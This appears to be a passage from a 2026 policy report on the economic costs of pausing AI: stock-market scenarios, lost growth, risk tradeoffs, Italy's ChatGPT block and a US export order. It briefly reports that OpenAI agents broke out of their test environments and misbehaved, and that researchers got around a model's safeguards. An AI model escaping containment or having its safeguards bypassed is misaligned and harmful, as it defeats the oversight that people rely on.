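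Press accounts of the IMF's figures differ. Phoenix, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the slump could cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.4% of world GDP by 2028, perhaps from a milder scenario. A year earlier, the IMF had modeled a moderate fall in AI shares with somewhat tighter credit, which lowered world growth by 0.4%, according to its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026).

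| Estimate | What happens to AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics | Spending falls 10% in a year | US growth about 0.1% lower |
| Furman | The data center boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | US growth lower by about 0.5 points, then 0.25 |
| IMF, October 2025 | A moderate fall in shares, with tighter credit | World growth 0.4% lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | A sharp fall in investment and a steep fall in asset prices | World GDP 1.1% lower and US output 1.8% lower by 2028 |

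The IMF's estimate of the loss for the United States is two to three times Furman's. One likely reason is that asset prices fall further in the IMF's scenario and weaken other economies too, which reduces demand for American exports. The IMF presents its scenario as a risk and not a forecast.

None of these estimates describes a government pause. In the IMF's scenario, investors decide that AI will not be profitable. During a pause, companies could keep selling their existing AI, and investors would know that development might resume on a set date. A pause should therefore be milder than the IMF's slump, unless investors doubted that the government would ever lift it.

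AI shares might fall even without a pause. Capital Economics expects the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to lose more than 20% by the end of that year (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). If that forecast is right, a pause would bring forward losses that were coming anyway, although voters would probably blame the government for all of them. Furman is less certain, and says he changes his mind from day to day about whether AI is a bubble (Krugman 2026, *Bubbel Trubbel*).

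### One investor's model of a two-year pause

A May 2026 post on the Bayesian Investor blog tried to estimate what a pause would do to share prices, partly to help its writer protect his own investments. In his scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their former speed. He estimated that the S&P 500 would fall 27.8% at once and still be down 17.6% a year later. Chip companies would lose 56% of their value, hyperscalers 34% and frontier developers 69%. Shares in companies outside AI would fall 12% but recover almost all of that within a year.

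He describes some of his assumptions as "fairly arbitrary" and shows how the immediate fall changes when he varies them.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Main case | Most severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI to economic growth | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| Dependence of AI's value on new training | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Growth of compute if demand were unlimited | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
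| Progress that rules allow after the pause | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |

In this model, a one-year pause does nearly as much damage as a four-year one. Most of the fall must therefore come from lower expectations for the years after the pause, when governments in the model allow only half the normal rate of progress.

He assumes that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040 and AI companies' revenue to reach $200 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. He says this is his estimate of what markets would believe, not his own forecast. He doesn't replace this assumption with ordinary growth in any of his tables, so even his mildest combination, a fall of 18.9%, probably depends on investors expecting an extraordinary boom.

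A simple calculation shows why growth matters so much. If a company's revenue stops growing for two years and then resumes at the old rate, g, its revenue in every later year is lower by this proportion:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + g)²

A pause would reduce the later revenue of a company growing 5% a year by 9%. The loss would be 31% at 20% growth and 62% at 63% growth, the rate the blog assumes for AI revenue until 2028. Share values would therefore fall more if the pause came after investors had begun to expect explosive growth.

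The model also gives an odd "implied" loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector. That is nearly 12 times the total value of all shares in its version of the S&P 500, while the forecast fall is about $20 trillion. The forecast is one investor's illustration of how a pause might affect markets, and governments should not use it as an estimate of the cost.

### How markets have reacted to talk of slowing down

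The best real test of how markets would react came on Monday, September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Nvidia's shares fell 3.15%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. An index of American chip companies dropped about 6% in early trading, and the power equipment makers Bloom Energy and GE Vernova lost 8.9% and 7.6%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. But the S&P 500 was down only 0.6%.

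Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet rose almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, though The Straits Times reported that Meta fell, perhaps at a different hour. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their costs fell. Shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose, according to IBTimes Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors*, since slower progress might protect them from competition from AI.

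Luria also doubted that the companies would slow down, because none had announced a halt to training. Share prices therefore moved in response to a small change in the chance of a slowdown. Dividing the fall in prices by that change gives a rough estimate of how far they would fall if a slowdown were certain. If investors had come to think a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, a 6% fall in chip shares would imply a 60% fall if it were certain, close to Bayesian Investor's 56%. A 0.6% fall in the S&P 500 would imply only a 6% fall, far less than the blog's 27.8%. Nobody knows how much the probability changed, but by this method chip shares would fall ten times as far as the S&P 500 whatever the change was.

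Other news also affected prices that day. Oil passed $108 a barrel, the interest rate on 10-year US government bonds reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also said that, for safety reasons, the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That may help explain why the shares of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%.

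The effect of OpenAI's interruptions is harder to judge from market prices because OpenAI has no listed shares. Its forced pauses and the release it cancelled in September came after its agents broke out of their test environments. According to Parrack, the company also had to notify more than 100 organizations of its agents' misbehavior. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the main stock indices fell about 4 to 6% in the three months to late November. But investors were worried about AI profits in general, and borrowing costs were rising.

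The fall in November was much larger than September's. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week and then recovered part of it. The Bank of England found that some investors had made the swings worse but that little of the trouble had spread to other markets. This is encouraging evidence that AI shares can fall a long way without causing a credit crisis. A pause might put more strain on lenders, though, because it would reduce developers' expected earnings as well as their share prices.

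Anthropic's postponement of its next main training run is too small to test what a pause would do to the economy. The AI Futures Project estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which suggests that a company can survive short delays. But Anthropic chose those delays itself, at times when it could withstand them.

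### The first-year cost of each kind of pause

A simple formula, based on Furman's figures for investment and Bivens's for household spending, gives a rough comparison of the five measures:

first-year cost = 25% of the fall in AI investment + 2% of the fall in household wealth

The 25% is the share of AI investment that stays in the United States. Investment starts at 2.5% of GDP, and GDP is about $34 trillion based on Furman's figures. The falls in the table are assumptions. The largest loss of wealth, $10 trillion, is taken from Bivens's example.

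| Measure | Assumed fall in AI investment | Assumed loss of household wealth | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before release | 5% | $0.5 trillion | 0.1% of GDP |
| Ban on training above a threshold | 20% | $3 trillion | 0.3% |
| Cap on research compute | 30% | $5 trillion | 0.5% |
| Ban on new data centers | 80% | $5 trillion | 0.8% |
| Ban on superintelligence that removes current models | 90% | $10 trillion | 1.2% |

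These figures leave out the Federal Reserve's response and a possible wave of defaults, either of which could change them a good deal. The Fed could reduce the loss by cutting interest rates, or by raising them less than it had planned. A wave of defaults would increase the loss and could make even a narrow ban on training expensive.

A waiting period costs little because companies can keep using their data centers to run older models. A ban on new data centers costs more than a ban on training because it directly stops construction and purchases. The data center ban's effect on share prices is the least certain, because owners of existing data centers could charge more, as they did in Singapore. The cost estimate for a ban on superintelligence is probably too low if the law covers today's models, because it leaves out the work that people already do with them. If the law covered only future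 systems, the cost would be closer to that of a training ban.

Large banks expect the American economy to grow by 1.9 to 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*. Subtracting the cost of a training ban from these forecasts leaves 1.6 to 2.2%, and subtracting the cost of the broadest ban in the table still leaves 0.7 to 1.3%. Growth would probably stay weak in the second year as households adjusted to their losses and companies cancelled projects they had not yet begun.

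## How much growth is lost when better AI arrives later?

A middle estimate is that a one-year delay in better AI would cost the United States perhaps 5% of one year's output, or $1.7 trillion, spread over about two decades. The loss would be close to zero if existing models can supply most of AI's benefits, and could exceed a third of a year's output if most of those benefits require better models. This loss would be in addition to the first-year losses from lower share prices and investment.

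### A formula for the cost of waiting

Suppose AI eventually raises output by a share L, and a share s of that gain needs models that nobody has built yet. The rest comes from adoption of existing models, which can continue during a pause. A delay of d years then costs:

loss = s × L × d years of output

To see why, picture the gain from new models as a curve, b(t), that starts at zero, rises as firms adopt the models, and levels off at s × L. A pause moves the whole curve d years later without changing its shape. The total loss is the area between the two curves:

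∫ [b(t) − b(t − d)] dt = s × L × d

The later curve reaches each level d years after the earlier one, so the area between them is d wide at every height and s × L high. The speed of adoption affects how many years the loss is spread over, but not the total.

The formula measures each year's loss as a share of that year's output and weights all years equally, but economists usually discount later income. If the discount rate is two percentage points above normal growth and the gains build up evenly over 20 years, discounting reduces the loss by almost a fifth.

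The formula also holds only if progress resumes at its old speed. If researchers keep finding better methods during the pause, developers could make up some of the lost time afterward. But if researchers have left or investors have lost confidence, the loss would be larger.

### How much might AI raise output?

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. He wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade and save about 14% on each, which would raise productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. GDP would rise somewhat more, because higher productivity attracts investment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*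 (2026) uses 1.25% as the midpoint of his GDP estimates.

Newer data give much higher estimates of the growth AI would add. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's figures with an estimate that Anthropic made in January 2026. Both start from tasks that account for 18 to 20% of wages. But Acemoglu assumes that firms will find AI worth using on only about a quarter of those tasks, and he bases his estimate of the savings on experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic looked at real conversations with Claude in late 2025 and found that people finished tasks 9 to 12 times as fast. It estimates 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06. The adjusted range is easier to believe, because people tend to use a chatbot for tasks it does well and because Anthropic sells Claude.

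Many growth economists expect bottlenecks to limit how much AI raises growth. If production needs many different tasks and one can't easily replace another, the tasks that improve slowly, called weak links, limit total output. Suppose software makes up 2% of GDP and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is one half. Even an unlimited supply of free software would then raise GDP by only about 2%.

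Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model and find that, task by task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines, but the tasks still done by people limit total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their figures imply that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

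In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the view that automation will come sooner than Charles Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another 2026 model, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks.

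*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of opinion, covering academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in each group expects growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. In that case, respondents expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, 2026).

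In the rapid case, they also expect roughly 10 million fewer jobs and expect the richest tenth to hold 80% of wealth. A delay would postpone these changes too, but L measures only total output, not who receives it.

The highest forecast in the range is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also models a slower case in which growth climbs to 18% a year by 2045. Output that year would be more than four times what it would have been without AI.

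Economic statistics can't yet show how much growth is lost when better AI arrives later. The economist Alex Imas keeps a running review of the evidence, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, which at first reported that gains on individual tasks weren't showing up in national data. He changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the national data, because he thinks the revised figures show signs of AI.

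### How much of the gain needs new models?

The share s probably rises with L. Acemoglu's estimate is based on what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do, so none of the gain he estimates needs a new model. Extremely rapid growth would need AI that can do far more than today's, so almost all of it would depend on new models. So a pause would be expensive only if better AI would be transformative, however valuable existing AI already is.

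During a pause of a year or two, firms would still have plenty to gain from existing models. On Acemoglu's assumptions, in ten years firms will still not be using AI for three-quarters of the tasks that GPT-4 could help with. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its adoption timeline on earlier technologies such as the computer, which also took many years to spread.

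Software is the best place to see how much of AI's ability turns into output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

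With every generation of tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). The number of new apps in four large app stores rose overall, but total use of apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still have to do in reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means neither replaces the other well. In a simplified, single-stage version of their model, if writing code made up half the work behind a release, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%.

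The same data also show that newer tools led to more software releases. The first generation, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised releases by about 10%. Agents that write and edit code on their own brought the total to 30%. Had progress stopped after the first generation, developers would have missed about two-thirds of the gain. Part of that may come from better software around the models, but the effects followed the dates of major model launches. A pause might still cost little, because companies could use the time to improve how they review and release software. However, a future model that could review code reliably would remove a bottleneck that today's models leave in place.

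The study can't measure software quality directly, and it leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Generative AI use is also most advanced in software, so other industries have more to gain from existing models. For the economy as a whole, an s of one half seems a reasonable middle assumption.

### Three worked cases

The table applies the formula to a one-year delay. The low case uses Acemoglu's GDP estimate. The middle case assumes that AI accounts for the extra half a percentage point of growth in the survey's median forecast and that this extra growth lasts 20 years. The high case assumes 20 years of growth at 3.5% instead of 1.7%. The values of s are assumptions.

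| Forecast | L | s | Loss from a one-year delay | In dollars, at today's US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.25% | 10% | 0.13% of a year's output | $43 billion |
| Middle | 10% | 50% | 5% | $1.7 trillion |
| High | 40% | 90% | 36% | $12 trillion |

A six-month pause would cost half as much, and a two-year pause twice as much. In the middle case, the loss averages about 0.24% of output a year over 21 years, which few people would notice. But the total is about 17 times the 0.3% of GDP that a training ban might cost in its first year. Anthropic's adjusted estimate also gives an L of about 10%, but from existing models alone. If that is right, s could be much lower than one half, in which case the middle estimate of the loss is too high.

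### Why the formula fails for runaway growth

If AI permanently raises the growth rate, the gains never level off, and a delay leaves output lower in every later year. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses a discount rate of 4%, normal growth of 2%, and growth with the new technology of either 2.6% or 3.8%. If the whole economy switched to the new technology a year late and nothing went wrong, the discounted loss would be 42% of a year's output with 2.6% growth and almost nine years' output with 3.8% growth.

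The second loss is so large because the discount rate is barely higher than the growth rate, so output centuries from now counts almost as much as output today. That loss is only 1.8% of all future output. A government could reasonably call the same delay enormous or minor, depending on which comparison it used.

The problem is worse in models where growth accelerates until output becomes infinite on a certain date, called a singularity. A delay moves that date back, and the gap between output with and without the delay grows without limit as the original date approaches. Adding up lost output then makes no sense, and the loss has to be judged by how much better unlimited wealth would make people's lives.

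### What Italy lost when it blocked ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is an example of a government removing a tool that people already use. The country's data protection authority imposed the block on April 1, citing privacy concerns, and lifted it in late April after OpenAI responded to them.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. On an average day, 2.4% of these users published a release, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

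Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points on Google's scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers lost time finding these workarounds.

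Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that study with a revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which suggests the opposite. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Experienced programmers' total output didn't change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days of the block, and the quality of their work improved. The chatbot may have been slowing them down with mistakes they couldn't easily spot.

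*Beyond Code* (2025) found that the productivity of Italian open-source developers fell 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterward. Together, the studies suggest a small loss or none, and the widely quoted 50% is a poor guide.

These programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and ChatGPT was only a few months old. A similar block in 2026 would probably do much more harm, because people use far better tools for much more of their work. Such a block would be a useful comparison for a superintelligence ban that took current models out of use, but not for a pause in training. A training pause wouldn't interrupt anyone's work, and people would lose only improvements they have never had. They also couldn't use a VPN to reach a model that nobody has trained, although they could turn to foreign models if only one country paused.

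### How much risk would a delay have to avert?

A delay is worth its cost if it prevents enough harm. American economists often value a life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. At that value, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth about 100 years of GDP. In the middle case, a one-year delay would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. In the high case, it would have to lower that chance by 0.36 points, or about one in 280. People who think AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and that a year of safety work would noticeably lower that risk, should find even the high cost acceptable.

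This calculation values extra income at the same rate however rich people become. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, drops that assumption. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by a rate g but carries a yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society should keep using it as long as:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption ≤ g / δ

A year of life for the average American is now worth about six times what that person consumes in a year, so the left-hand side is about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, and it makes sense to continue until growing wealth raises the left-hand side to 10. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is only 5, and society should stop immediately.

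How long society should use AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth the same, and society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment when society adopts advanced AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

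| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can only make a life so good, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than fast growth does. By the same reasoning, getting rich a year later is a small loss for people who are already comfortable. The delay matters more to poor people, who Jones notes would reasonably accept more risk.

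These limits compare using AI with never using it, but a pause only postpones it. The value of waiting depends on whether safety research makes AI safer in the meantime. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added the option of pausing to Jones's model. A programming error affected the original results, and in the corrected 2025 results a pause was the best choice in some cases.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives another reason why the growth lost by waiting might be small compared with the danger. Large gains will take time because AI must first take over nearly all the weak links, but breaking only one could cause great harm, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

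Acemoglu and Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology. In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will prove disastrous, and if so, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to give it up. By their formula, each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still to come, to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. It is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, over about 40 years if growth with the technology is 2.6% and almost 60 if it is 3.8%.

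In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, and because a short delay loses only a small fraction of its very large future benefits.

Their model assumes that people learn about a technology's dangers at the same rate whether or not they use it. If using it in a few sectors taught them more, faster adoption could be better. The model is also about adoption, which a training pause would not restrict. It supports keeping existing AI out of the most dangerous uses until people know more, and it supports a pause only if better AI would be dangerous as soon as anyone built it.

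### The human cost of delayed medicine

The strongest economic case against delay is that better AI could save lives. In Jones's model with γ = 2, the acceptable existential risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI halves the death rate, because people gain years of life as well as consumption.

The delay formula also applies to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If new AI models eventually prevented 1% of deaths each year, a one-year delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths, most of them outside the country that paused. If they prevented 10%, it would lead to 6.2 million. Nobody knows the right percentage. The formula may overstate the loss if clinical trials limit how quickly new drugs reach patients, since a drug discovered a year earlier might only wait longer for testing.

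The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about superintelligence, takes the argument much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He supposes that superintelligence would stop aging. People now have about 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those numbers, launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance that it would kill everyone at once.

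Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying in that year, since those who die would miss the longer life that superintelligence could bring. The table gives some of the waits from the simplest version of the paper's model, which values all future years of life equally.

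| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's planner launches after eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. Waiting would be justified only if a year of safety work lowered the risk by about two percentage points, 40 times the reduction needed in the middle case above, which counted only lost output. How large the loss from a pause looks therefore depends heavily on whether one believes superintelligence would soon end aging.

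The result also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. To someone who cares mainly about those generations, extinction is far worse than a delay of a few years. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

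Bostrom thinks developers should often move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then wait some months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn fastest by studying the real system. This counts against pausing training now, but it relies on companies and governments being able to stop when they are most tempted to continue. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

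Older and sicker people have more to lose from a delay than young and healthy people, who are more likely to live until a safer launch. A government could reduce the conflict between these groups by letting developers keep building specialized medical AI during a pause. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then carry a lower risk of dying first than waiting 10 years does today.

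## What does it cost a country to fall behind in AI?

A country that fell several months behind in AI would probably lose little productivity, because most of the gain from a general-purpose technology comes from using it widely. It could lose much more if foreign suppliers cut off its access, if an enemy had better hacking tools, or if AI sped up its own development so much that months mattered as much as years do now.

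These dangers belong to four separate losses, and each depends on different things.

| What a country can lose | Does it need the best model? | Does it need wide adoption? | Does it need its own compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from selling AI | For the most demanding customers | No, customers can be abroad | Yes, or it must share the income |
| Productivity from using AI | Rarely | Yes | No, if it can rent |
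| Security of access | No, a good model it controls will do | No, and heavy use makes a cutoff more costly | Yes |
| Military power | Mainly in cyberattack and defense | Yes, in the armed forces and industry | Yes, to run many copies |

### Income from selling AI

Inventors usually keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, while customers got nearly all the rest. AI companies may keep more, because so few of them can build frontier models.

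Leading AI companies may still struggle to keep customers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that AI products have few network effects, meaning that a model doesn't become much more useful to one customer because others use it too. If customers can switch easily, a leader that paused would lose some as soon as a foreign company had a better model, but it could win them back after the pause.

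A country that falls behind in AI could lose a good deal of money. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew more than ninefold in a year. But sellers of AI have to share their revenue with whoever owns the chips. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing capacity from its competitor xAI. A country with plenty of compute could therefore keep earning money from AI even if its own models were no longer the best.

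### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain industrial leadership by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout the economy, not by inventing them first. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is useful in many industries, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding tests this argument against the more common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries early.

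In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American factories adopted in one industry after another, and to schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan took a large share of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, partly because American companies used computers more widely and American universities trained more people to program them.

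Ding's remaining case, Britain in the first Industrial Revolution, is less clear. He stresses the country's many skilled mechanics, but British inventors also created much of the machinery, so it is hard to separate the effects of invention from those of adoption. All three cases spanned decades, which gave countries time to learn from one another.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Differences in this delay explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that adoption delays in poor and rich countries had converged, but that poor countries used the technologies less intensively. This gap in use accounted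 for the growing difference in incomes during the 20th century.

Most countries get most of their technology from abroad. In a 2004 review, Wolfgang Keller reported estimates that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries.

A short delay in getting new models matters less than slow adoption. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, as in the median forecast discussed earlier. A country that always got new models six months late would have output about 0.25% lower than it would with no delay. A country that got them immediately but took five years longer to put them to use would have output 2.5% lower. If AI added 1.8 points a year, the losses would be 0.9% and 9%.

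### If AI speeds up its own development

In all these historical cases, people had to make the improvements, but AI has begun to help improve itself. This is the best reason to think the first country to reach a new level of AI might gain far more than earlier inventors did.

Suppose that, beyond some level of capability, AI makes research ten times as fast. A country that reached this level six months before its rival would make five years of progress, at today's pace, before the rival got there. That might be enough to develop weapons or products that nobody else could match. Companies might also adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies, because capable AI could help redesign how they operate.

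Arbel and Tokson think self-improving AI is the one possible case for a lasting lead, but they doubt it, because each improvement usually takes more effort than the one before and the supply of chips and electricity would limit growth. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. That seems too optimistic, since a rival that began six months late would stay six months behind unless it learned from the leader or the leader's progress slowed.

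Ding's argument is a good guide to ordinary growth but not to progress that accelerates this much, and nobody knows whether that will happen. The possibility of such acceleration is also a main reason for wanting a pause, since people would have less time to notice and correct a dangerous mistake. A country deciding whether to pause alone has to weigh that danger against the chance that a rival reaches the critical level first.

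### Europe and Britain as buyers

European countries already depend on foreign AI. Birchall reports that the European Union buys more than 80% of its digital products and infrastructure from abroad. Mistral, the French company often described as Europe's AI champion, still trails the leading American developers. Britain has no major AI developer of its own; Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

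Europe also invests much less in AI than the United States. Stanford's AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $4.5 billion in Britain. In 2026 Meta alone planned to spend $125 billion on equipment and buildings, more than Germany's defense budget, but its models still lagged behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI has reportedly paused plans for a large British data center because of high energy costs and uncertainty about regulation.

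This dependence has not kept Europeans from using AI. Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least 10 employees used it in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5% in Romania. Danish and Romanian companies can buy the same American models, so access can't explain the difference. In a survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 23% of British businesses were using AI in September 2025. These surveys count a company that uses AI occasionally the same as one that relies on it every day, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone has gained.

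Buyers don't always gain as much as inventors, however. After 1995 American productivity grew faster than Europe's, especially in industries that used computers heavily, although Europeans could buy the same computers. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American-owned companies in Europe got more from computers than other companies there, and traced this mainly to how those companies managed people. A country could therefore benefit from computers without owning the computer industry, provided its companies knew how to use them.

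### The June 2026 order

Europe's position looks much less secure if the supplier's government can withdraw the product, as the American government did in the Anthropic case in June 2026. Krueger cites that case as proof that it can stop an AI company.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of approved organizations, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for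 everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). EFF, an American digital rights group, called the order arbitrary because models with similar abilities faced no such controls.

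The order also relied on a broad reading of the law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department had long told companies that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

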